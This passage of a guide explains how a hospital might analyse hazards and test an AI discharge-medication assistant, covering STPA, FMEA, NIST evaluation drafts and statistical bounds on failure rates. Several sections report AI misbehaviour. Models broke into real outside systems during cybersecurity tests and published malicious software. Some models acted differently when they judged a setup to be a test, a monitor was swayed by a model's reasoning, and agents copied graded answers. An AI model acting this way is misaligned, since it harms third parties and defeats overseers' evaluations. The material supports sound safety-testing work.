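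The estimates are broad bands, often spanning a factor of ten, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 means 10 to 100 errors a year, so the hospital can't use it to tell whether it is within a limit of 10. Bands are more useful for severe events with no track record, such as a faulty update that changes doses throughout the hospital overnight.

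Jackson and colleagues accept, in a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, that the list will be incomplete. The report concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but much of its reasoning applies to smaller systems. If a model covers only some of the ways harm can occur, its result may be best read as a lower bound. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since more parameters can make a guess look precise. The participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. The participants also wanted developers to record each assumption and update the model when evidence shows that one is wrong.

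The report describes Wisakanto and colleagues' framework as robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. The framework's central problem also remains open, because nobody can check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened. The hospital has less of this problem because dosing errors are common enough to count.

Because the total from known routes is only a lower bound, the hospital should expect to exceed its limit of 10 errors a year if those routes alone add up to 10. It could require the known routes to total no more than 7, leaving 3 for any it has missed. There is no formula for the size of this margin, but if the hospital left no margin, it would be assuming that its list of routes is complete.

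Two teams that list hazards separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one lists 30 hazards, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. If the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about 4 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

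The hospital can also shorten the list by limiting what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only read records and write drafts has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change prescriptions, message patients and install new tools. Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with a narrow task for this reason. The objection about unlisted failures is hardest to answer for general-purpose agents with broad permissions, and some organisations would do better to withhold those permissions than to attempt the analysis.

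### Which method to use when

| Method | Best use | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Prompts for causes the team hasn't considered | Before the first meeting | No reliable rates |
| STPA | Problems between people, software and management | While the design can still change | No probabilities |
| FMEA | Failures of individual parts and steps | Once the team knows the parts | Misses harm in which no part fails |
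| Fault tree | Checking a few serious events against a tolerance | Once there are measured rates | Misleading if it omits shared causes |
| Probabilistic risk assessment with bands | Severe events with little data | Before giving a system broad abilities or permissions | Too coarse for a limit such as 10 a year |

*Beyond the ML Model* recommends starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how a system's parts interact is usually harder than changing one part. Someone who knows one step in detail can do an FMEA of it, but STPA needs people who understand the whole process.

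A small hospital with only two days for this work could spend the first day drawing the control structure and going through the unsafe control actions. On the second, it could build a fault tree for serious dosing errors and look for causes that appear in more than one branch. The group should include a pharmacist, a ward nurse, someone who understands the software, and the manager who sets the pharmacists' workload, since the others can identify an unsafe target but have no authority to change it.

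## Designing tests for the failure modes

In the discharge assistant's FMEA, the highest risk priority number went to the outdated medication list, which comes from an overnight copy of the records. The team proposed a software block as a remedy, but it has no grounds for lowering the rating until someone tests the block.

A rough calculation shows why this test matters, though its figures are invented, like all those for the hospital. Suppose a doctor changes a prescription after the overnight copy in 1 discharge in 50, and 1 in 40 of those changes would cause a serious error if the assistant missed it. Without the block, the assistant would write 2,000 drafts a year from outdated lists, and 50 would contain serious errors. That is within the assistant's allowance of 100, but the allowance depends on pharmacists catching 90% of the errors. If they see the same overnight copy, nearly all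 50 could reach patients, almost five times the hospital's limit.

### Turning a failure mode into a test

The team should write down five things before it runs anything.

| Part of the test | Outdated medication list (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant never drafts from a list older than the latest change to the patient's prescriptions |
| Conditions | The version staff will use, with a copy of the record system that includes the overnight copying |
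| Cases | 300 old records with a change after the overnight copy, and 100 without one |
| Pass rule | No draft from an outdated list in the 300, and a normal draft in at least 98 of the 100 |
| What the result changes | A pass lowers the occurrence rating. A failure stops the release until the team fixes the block and repeats the whole test |

The claim has to be narrow enough for a result to contradict it. Almost no evidence could disprove "The assistant copes well with medication changes", because people could always argue about what "well" means.

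The test conditions are easy to get wrong. If the test system reads the live medication list directly, the list is never out of date, so the failure can't happen and the assistant passes every case. The team can catch this by running a few cases with the block switched off. If the assistant still passes them, something is wrong with the test.

The team also has to look deliberately for records that changed after the overnight copy, because a random sample of 300 old records would include only about 6. It could choose 100 in which the doctor stopped a drug, 100 with a new dose and 100 with a new drug. It should vary the timing, with some changes hours before the request and others while the assistant is writing. The late changes are the most likely to expose a fault, since the block might check the list a second before the doctor changes it.

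The test includes the 100 records without a change to catch a block that stops every draft, which would pass the first half of the test. The pass rule allows two failures among these 100 for ordinary interruptions such as a dropped connection. It allows none among the 300 because ordinary software compares the two times and should give the same result on every run. The model's wording varies from run to run, so a test of it would need a different rule. Deciding whether 300 cases without a failure are enough requires a statistical calculation.

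The test isn't worth running if no result would change what the hospital does. Even a pass wouldn't change the detection rating, because the block doesn't help the pharmacist notice an outdated list.

Passing the 400 cases would also leave a gap, because they verify the block but don't validate the assistant. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose a doctor writes "stop the blood thinner" in a handwritten note and never enters it in the medication list. The block has no change to detect, so it works as specified and the patient still goes home with the wrong instructions. To validate the assistant, a pharmacist would have to compare finished drafts with what the doctors decided.

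### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

A hospital with dozens of serious failure modes needs a way to organise its tests. NIST published a draft method for this, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An organisation follows its four stages to build an assessment around its own objectives. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the stages.

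| Stage | What the hospital might do (invented) |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | State what it needs to know: does the assistant keep serious dosing errors within the limit when prescriptions change late? |
| Define and construct | Choose what to measure, then write the cases and pass rules |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests and keep the logs |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Compare the results, look for conflicts and decide what they support |

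These stages result in a TEVV-Athlon, an assessment made up of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks. Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft also includes a constructed example and practical guidance.

For the discharge assistant, the Events might be a simulated week of discharges, a session in which pharmacists review drafts with planted errors, and a supervised trial on one ward. The Tools could include the assistant's logs and the form two pharmacists use to grade each draft. The Blocks might be the age of the medication list, the rate of serious errors and the share that pharmacists catch.

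This arrangement is useful because two Events can supply data on the same Block. If pharmacists catch 95% of errors in the planted-error session and 80% on the ward, the team has to explain the difference before using either figure. A team that ran only the session would have reported 95% without investigating further.

According to Marks, NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the hospital's contract pays the supplier a bonus if the assistant never uses a list with an old timestamp. The supplier could earn the bonus by updating the timestamp without updating the list.

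Marks, a risk consultant, likes the framework because it doesn't give every organisation the same checklist of tests. He suggests asking what the team wanted to learn, why it chose its measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test. The last question is probably the most useful to an assessor, because reports of successful tests rarely mention tests that weren't run.

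But an organisation that designs its own assessment can choose Events that its system will pass, much as it can choose a tolerance it already meets. He doesn't dwell on this drawback of flexibility, but the hospital can limit it by linking the assessment to the FMEA and the STPA, so that every serious failure mode and unsafe control action gets a test or a written reason for having none.

### What each method can establish

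| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Use for the outdated list (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | How systems compare on the same tasks | May have little to do with the hospital's patients | Can the model spot a conflict between two medication lists? |
| Simulation | How the whole system behaves in chosen situations | The simulation may leave out the cause of the failure | A week of made-up discharges with late changes |
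| Stress and fault injection | Whether safeguards work when something breaks | Doesn't give the ordinary failure rate | Delay the overnight copy by a day |
| Incident replay | Whether a known failure would recur | Covers only failures that somebody noticed | Rerun a discharge in which staff missed a stopped drug |
| Red-teaming | That a failure is possible | Doesn't establish how often it happens | Ask staff to get a draft despite the block |
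| Field test | What happens with real users | Slow, usually small, and can cause harm | A trial on one ward with a second pharmacist |

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement groups the recommended practices into three areas: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff. It says benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but can't meet every evaluation objective.

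The hospital could use a benchmark to choose between two models before it builds anything, but it should be clear about what the score means. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. ExecutiveGov reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. A model that correctly answers 190 of 200 questions on drug interactions is 95% accurate on those 200, but 95% is only an estimate of its accuracy on all the questions a hospital might ask. NIST illustrated its statistical approach with 22 models on three well-known benchmarks.

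NIST is extending this guidance to other types of evaluation. In November it requested comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about uplift, the extra ability people gain by using an AI system. The hospital could measure uplift by comparing pharmacists' work with and without the assistant, which a benchmark of the model alone can't do.

Simulation lets the team test events in sequence. In a simulated week, a doctor can stop a drug at 10:00, change her mind at 10:20 and restart it at half the dose at 10:40, while a nurse requests a draft after each change. The team knows the right answer each time because it wrote the scenario. But the simulation includes only what the team thought to include. If nobody thinks of handwritten notes, the simulated doctors will enter every change correctly, and the test won't cover changes that were only written by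 hand.

Stress tests and fault injection produce failures faster than ordinary use. Engineers have long run components hotter or harder than normal so that they fail sooner, and Pan and colleagues extend this accelerated testing to AI. A team can send more requests, put errors or hostile content into the inputs, or make the operating environment harsher.

The failure rate under stress isn't the rate patients will experience. Suppose the assistant writes a wrong draft in 30 of 100 cases when the overnight copy is a day late, and the copy is late for 1 draft in 1,000. The team multiplies the two:

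30/100 × 1/1,000 = 3/10,000

That is 30 wrong drafts a year. The calculation works only if the injected fault resembles the real one and the hospital knows how often the copy is late. Without that frequency, the hospital can tell from the 30% that there is a weakness, but not how much it matters.

Replaying real incidents is useful because nobody can dismiss the scenarios as unrealistic. Anthropic took the records of three of the incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests, restarted each from just before a harmful action, and let different models choose the next step. Newer models generally chose less harmful steps, but not reliably. Claude Opus 5 held back every time in one incident and almost never in another. If Anthropic had replayed only the incident in which Opus 5 always held back, it could have concluded that it had solved the problem.

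Anthropic points out that these replays started each model partway through another model's work and usually sampled only one step. A model can look dangerous in a situation it would never have reached itself, and one that behaves well for one step might misbehave later. The hospital should therefore rerun a past case from the beginning as well as from the moment before the error.

Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so one success shows that a failure is possible. Their success rate depends on their skill and patience, so it is a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. For the outdated medicine list, the best red-teamer may be a nurse in a hurry. If the block stops her draft, she might paste yesterday's medicines into the free-text box and try again. This would bypass the block without being an attack, so a team of only security experts could miss it.

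### Field tests and the ARIA pilot

In a field test, people use the system for something close to its real purpose. NIST explains that this can reveal what content they were exposed to and whether the interaction had good or bad effects, how often, and for whom.

NIST compared field tests with scripted prompts and red-teaming in a pilot of its ARIA programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while field testers used them as members of the public might.

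NIST (2025) lists eight scripted prompts for the meal planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The prompts add a budget, a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for food that is "the more raw, the better". Field testers instead planned a meal around their own diet and continued until they had what they needed. Afterwards they rated the application, and trained annotators assessed the conversations.

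*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the pilot combined data from 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and the annotators. The pilot used a measurement tree, with answers to individual questions at the bottom and an overall risk score at the top. Each number in the tree summarises the numbers below it by a stated rule. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk that the application isn't valid or reliable.

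| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scripted prompts gave the lowest risk score for A and B but by far the highest for C. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for C's score. The users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled how people really plan meals. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. The pilot doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to assume that scripted tests are always too easy or always too hard.

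The overall score is the highest of the three, so it preserves the worst result. An average would have given C a score of 4.16 and hidden the 6.30. The hospital should also use its worst result, not an average, as its overall score.

Users and annotators could also disagree about the same application. Field testers' answers about whether application B had revealed spoilers gave a risk score of 0, the lowest possible. Annotators' judgements on whether it had broken its rules gave 3.26, according to NIST. The two questions differed, since withholding permitted information also broke the rules. Another explanation is that people who haven't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Patients may also fail to recognise a wrong dose, so a hospital that judged the assistant's safety by their satisfaction would learn whether its instructions were clear and polite but could miss dosing errors.

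These scores can't show which application is best, because each application in the table performed a different task. Greenberg and colleagues also say that the pilot doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot is valuable for its comparison of methods.

### Scoring an agent's actions as well as its answer

A test of an agent has to score its steps as well as its result, because an agent can produce a correct draft through an unacceptable process. For example, if no prescription has changed that day, the assistant could skip checking how old the list is and still write a correct draft.

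A test should score the assistant's steps against rules for what must happen and what must never happen. For example, the assistant must fetch the medication list after the latest prescription change, and it must never open another patient's record or continue after a failed request. Comparing each run with a single correct sequence is too strict, because the assistant could fetch the laboratory results before or after the medication list without any harm.

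Suppose the team scores 300 full drafts in this way.

| | Acceptable steps | Unacceptable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 270 | 18 |
| Wrong draft | 9 | 3 |

An outcome test would show a success rate of 96%, but only 90% of the runs were acceptable throughout. Failures in different cells also need different repairs. In the 9 runs with acceptable steps and a wrong draft, the assistant had what it needed and still made a mistake, so the team should look at the model or the prompt. The 18 correct drafts with unacceptable steps suggest that the software around the model is too permissive.

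Because an agent can act differently each time, one run per case isn't enough. Pan and colleagues recommend "all-of-k" reporting, in which a case counts as a success only if the system succeeds in all k runs. If the assistant has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs (0.9⁵). The lower figure better reflects the assistant's reliability for a ward that needs it to work every day.

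Agents can also get a good score without doing the task. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes how models can cheat on tests of agents and how automated analysis of transcripts, the records of each run, can help detect this. For example, an assistant could find the graded answers in a folder on the test system and copy them. Its draft would look perfect, and a reviewer could detect the copying only from the transcript.

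The software around the model can also affect test results. International guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves tests of agents largely to other documents because such tests raise extra problems. These include the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions) and the configuration of the sandbox, an isolated computer system for testing. A result obtained with the supplier's scaffolding may therefore not hold with the hospital's.

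### Why a good score can mislead

The most basic problem is that a test may not measure what the team cares about. In the ARIA pilot, NIST used television spoilers as a stand-in for private, proprietary and dangerous information, which let it test secrecy without handling sensitive material. But an application that withholds spoilers might still disclose a patient's diagnosis, and the pilot didn't test whether protecting spoilers predicts protecting sensitive information.

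The hospital has a similar problem if it uses a reading-ease formula to judge whether patients will understand the instructions. Short words and sentences raise the score, even if the instructions leave out which of two similar tablets to take in the morning. A better test is to ask patients to explain in their own words what they will take and when.

Test data can also leak into training. The model may then reproduce memorised answers, which inflates its score. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, NIST (2026) reduces this risk by testing models on data it keeps private.

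For the discharge assistant, the danger is testing on the same old discharge records used for fine-tuning. The team should test on records from after the training period, preferably from patients who don't appear in the training data. If the team sends failed cases to the supplier to help with repairs, the supplier may fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault, so the next round of testing needs new cases.

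Test conditions often differ from those in use. NIST warns in its outline for a testing standard that a component can work well in one setting and badly in another where people interact with it differently. Pharmacists in a quiet training room who know the drafts contain planted errors will probably read more carefully than pharmacists at the end of a Friday shift. The hospital should run the session at the ward's pace and mix a few planted errors into many good drafts.

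Graders also make mistakes. According to NIST, annotators in the ARIA pilot gave 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) they couldn't tell. Among the definite answers, 29% reported a violation, compared with 18% in a separate set of calibrated annotations. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the gap doesn't measure error, but a team should understand a gap that large before trusting either number.

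The system being graded may also persuade an AI grader. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record of one incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which included the claim that its surroundings were simulated. It flagged about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. In another incident, the monitor needed the reasoning to detect the problem, so removing it isn't a general solution. The hospital could have an AI grader score each draft twice, once with the assistant's explanation and once without, and send drafts with differing scores to a pharmacist.

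The last problem is that a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which does not happen when testing a pump. Anthropic gives this as one reason why auditing models before release will become harder, since models could behave better only while under evaluation.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation and counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action. The rate was 82% for Claude Mythos 5, and 31% and 33% for two newer models. In every such run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Since the situation was fake, the company can't be sure what the models would do in a real one. It also says the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

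A model's statement that it is in a test isn't a reliable guide either. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a team can't discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest.

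The hospital can at least avoid obvious signs of a test, such as fifty patients named "Test" who were all born on 1 January. It should also compare results from the test system with a pharmacist's review of live drafts. If the assistant makes twice as many serious errors on the ward as in the test, it may have detected the test, though easier test cases are a more likely cause.

### A test needs its own hazard analysis

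A test can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were trying to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers as part of test exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open without Anthropic or the partner knowing.

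Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The earliest dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

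The incidents caused real but limited harm. One model extracted data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the September assessment, Anthropic describes the incidents as serious but reports no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The evaluation organisation METR has an agreement to investigate independently, which would provide a check on Anthropic's account.

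Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to complete the task. The company still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, but fixing only the connection would not have changed the models' behaviour.

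Earlier safety tests hadn't revealed this behaviour because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. This is another example of an incomplete hazard list. The company's testers had considered what a model might do to a fictional target, but not what it might do if it couldn't reach the target but could still reach the outside world.

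Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new precautions, most of them simple. Evaluators should confirm before every evaluation that the test system is isolated and that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it. They should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about the test environment that could be false. A monitor should watch the run in real time, stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope, and alert a person.

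The hospital's tests are much less dangerous, but they deserve the same analysis. The team can spend an hour asking the STPA questions about the test: who controls it, what could go wrong, and how anyone would know if it did.

| Hazard created by the test (invented) | Control |
|---|---|
| A draft with a planted error reaches a patient | Software withdraws the draft as soon as the pharmacist decides, and the printer rejects it |
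| The test system sends a made-up prescription to a local pharmacy | Disconnect outgoing messages and confirm this before each run |
| A stress test slows the live record system | Use a separate copy and set a limit on requests |
| The assistant can't find a made-up patient and opens a real one's record | Give it access only to the test records |
| Someone switches off the block for a test and forgets to restore it | Switch it back on automatically and check it before the next live draft |

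For the first hazard, planting errors in the pharmacists' live queue gives the most realistic measure of how many they catch, but it is also the only version of the test that could poison a patient. The hospital could start in a training room and move to the ward only after showing that the printer rejects every planted draft.

The last row is easy to overlook because the danger begins after the test. Testers often have good reasons to remove a safeguard. Anthropic ran its models without their usual cybersecurity protections to measure what they could do, and the hospital has to switch off the block to check that its test can detect the original failure. While a safeguard is off, another control has to replace it, and one named person should be responsible for switching it back on.

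## How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose the software block passes its test because none of the drafts in 300 cases came from an outdated list. (The hospital's figures are again invented.) That doesn't prove the block always works, since a block that fails once in 1,000 cases would still pass about three times in four. But the hospital can calculate the highest failure rate still plausible after this result and compare it with the rate it can accept.

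### The rule of three

If a system fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound. At any higher failure rate, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

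For the block, 3/300 is 1%. The hospital writes 2,000 drafts a year after a late prescription change, so a 1% failure rate would let 20 through each year. If 1 in 40 of those contains a serious error, that is one serious error every two years, so 300 cases are enough.

The assistant as a whole needs far more tests. Its limit is 1 serious error per 1,000 drafts, for which the exact formula requires 2,995 error-free tests. If the hospital stopped after 1,000 error-free tests, it would have little evidence that the assistant meets the limit, because an assistant exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result.

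Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 tests for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight AI safety test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, so none of them could establish a rate as low as 1 in 1,000, even with a perfect score. The aviation standard of one failure in a billion would take about three billion clean runs (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026).

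The assistant's limit also assumes that pharmacists catch 90% of serious errors. If they caught 180 of 200 planted errors, the upper bound on the share they miss would be about 14%. At that miss rate, the assistant's limit would fall to 0.7 per 1,000, and the hospital would need about 4,300 error-free tests. The hospital could avoid this assumption by testing the sheets that pharmacists have approved, but the limit there is 1 in 10,000, so it would need nearly four months of discharges without a serious error.

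### Two errors in 3,000

The hospital runs 3,000 test drafts and finds 2 serious errors. The estimated rate is 2/3,000, or 0.67 per 1,000, which is below the limit.

To find the upper bound, the team looks for the rate at which two or fewer errors would have a 5% chance. If λ is the expected number of errors in the test, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives:

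e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05

The solution is λ = 6.3, and dividing by 3,000 gives an upper bound of 2.1 errors per 1,000 drafts, more than twice the limit. At 100,000 drafts a year and a 90% catch rate, 7 serious errors would reach patients each year at the estimated rate and 21 at the upper bound. The result doesn't establish whether the assistant is safe, so the managers will have to decide what to do.

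Every error raises the number of tests the hospital needs.

| Serious errors found | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A single failure also raises the number of runs needed when the limit on the failure rate is looser. In a test of software controlling a simulated robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) needed 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but 77 runs if one failed.

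Planning exactly 2,995 tests is a poor choice, even though it requires the fewest tests. An assistant whose true error rate was a third of the limit would still fail 63% of the time, because a single error is enough to fail. If the hospital planned 10,500 tests and allowed up to five errors, the same assistant would pass about 86% of the time, and an assistant exactly at the limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing.

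The 95% standard is also a convention. Kaur suggests basing the standard on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evidence so far favours neither rate, the hospital would need 9,204 clean tests to choose between a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 2,000. The ratio of 100 is a judgement, but at least people can debate it openly.

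### What breaks the arithmetic

The formulas assume independent tests. If the team makes its 3,000 drafts by writing 10 variations on each of 300 patients' records, an assistant that misreads one record may get all 10 wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 drafts provide roughly as much information as 1,580 independent ones. Kaur recommends this calculation only as an approximation and prefers a statistical model of the grouping for the final bound.

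The unit of counting can cause similar confusion. Kaur cites the published safety results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of these were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

A large sample can also come from the wrong population. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary conversation, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. But tests on one kind of input, however many, can't put an upper bound on the failure rate for another kind without some reason to think the two are alike.

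The main risk for the hospital is that its test cases include too few of some kinds of patient. Suppose people with kidney disease make up 10% of discharges but only 60 of the 3,000 test cases (2%). Even if all 60 drafts are right, the upper bound on the serious error rate for these patients is 5%, so there could be up to 500 serious errors in their 10,000 drafts a year.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a subtler problem. After finding 2 errors in 3,000 tests, the team may want to run another 3,300 and hope for no more errors. If the true error rate is the estimated 2 in 3,000, the chance of that is only 11%. Extending the test only when the team dislikes the result also biases it toward passing. Suppose the team checks after 2,995, 4,740 and 6,300 tests, and stops as soon as the error count is low enough to pass under the table. An assistant with an error rate exactly at the limit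 would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and more checks would raise that further.

The team can fix the number of tests in advance, or plan to check the results twice and require 97.5% confidence each time, which raises the number of error-free tests needed from 2,995 to about 3,690. It can also use bounds that stay valid whenever it stops testing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) recommends these bounds for repeated certification of AI agents. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, they require only modestly more tests.

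When counts are this small, an automated grader's mistakes can outnumber the real errors. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good drafts, it will report about 30 false errors alongside the 2 real ones, so a pharmacist has to check every flag. Missed errors are worse, because nobody checks the drafts the grader passes. If it misses one serious error in five, the bound rises from 2.1 to about 2.6 per 1,000. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores as especially dangerous, and provides tests that correct for the judge's bias. The hospital would still need to run its grader on drafts with known errors to find out how many it misses.

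The bound applies only to the version the team tested. The team will want to repair whatever caused the 2 errors, but it can't then report zero errors in 3,000 drafts, because those drafts came from the old version. The repaired assistant needs a new sample. If two pharmacists each grade 3,000 drafts at 20 an hour, they will spend 300 hours in total. A hospital that accepts every update from its supplier may never have a valid bound for the version in use.

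### Getting it right every time

The hospital's tolerance sets a limit on the average error rate, which can be measured by running each case once. Single runs don't distinguish an assistant that always fails on the same few patients from one that occasionally fails on any patient. The hospital can investigate consistent failures and perhaps exclude those patients, but occasional failures can occur even in cases the assistant passed before.

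For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and arranged them in 136 families of four similar questions. They ran 18 models six times on each question.

They then estimated the chance that a model would answer correctly on four runs out of four. If a model got c of its n runs right, the chance that k runs drawn at random from those n are all correct is:

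C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A model that was right five times out of six therefore scores 5/15, or one third. For a whole family, they multiplied the scores of its four questions, so full marks required 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 86% on the family measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every run had to be right.

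If each run had failed independently at the same rate, the top five would have averaged only about 60%. They did better because models failed some questions every time, and repeated failures on one question count against only one family. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Failures within a family had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, so the 0.1 in the design-effect example is realistic, at least for questions of this sort.

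These percentages aren't rates to expect in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had answered wrongly. Individual testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. An AI judge marked the answers, and a second model checked those marked wrong and rated only 3% as possibly acceptable. That check didn't cover answers marked correct, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge missed, which is the more important error for safety.

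The study also shows that a system can easily change without a new model. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to its highest setting, its score on the family measure rose from 35% to 68%. If the hospital tested its assistant at high effort and then lowered the setting to save money, it would need to test again.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a consistency score that separates consistent failure from intermittent failure. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An assistant that is always wrong would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the error rate.

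NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) more formally separates variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. In one comparison, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical arguments. Compared with the argument questions, their results were more consistent on each table question but varied more from one table question to the next.

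The hospital can use this split to decide how to spend its testing time. Extra runs are informative if the assistant is inconsistent on the same case, but if results differ mostly between patients, the team needs more patients. Running 300 cases ten times each is not a substitute for testing on 3,000 patients. NIST notes that mixed models often give narrower confidence intervals but rely on more assumptions, and a hospital with only 2 errors has very little data to check those assumptions.

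### Rare harm on the road

Developers of driverless cars have faced this problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that developers would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate safety. Their best-known figure also comes from the rule of three. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported at the time. The most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

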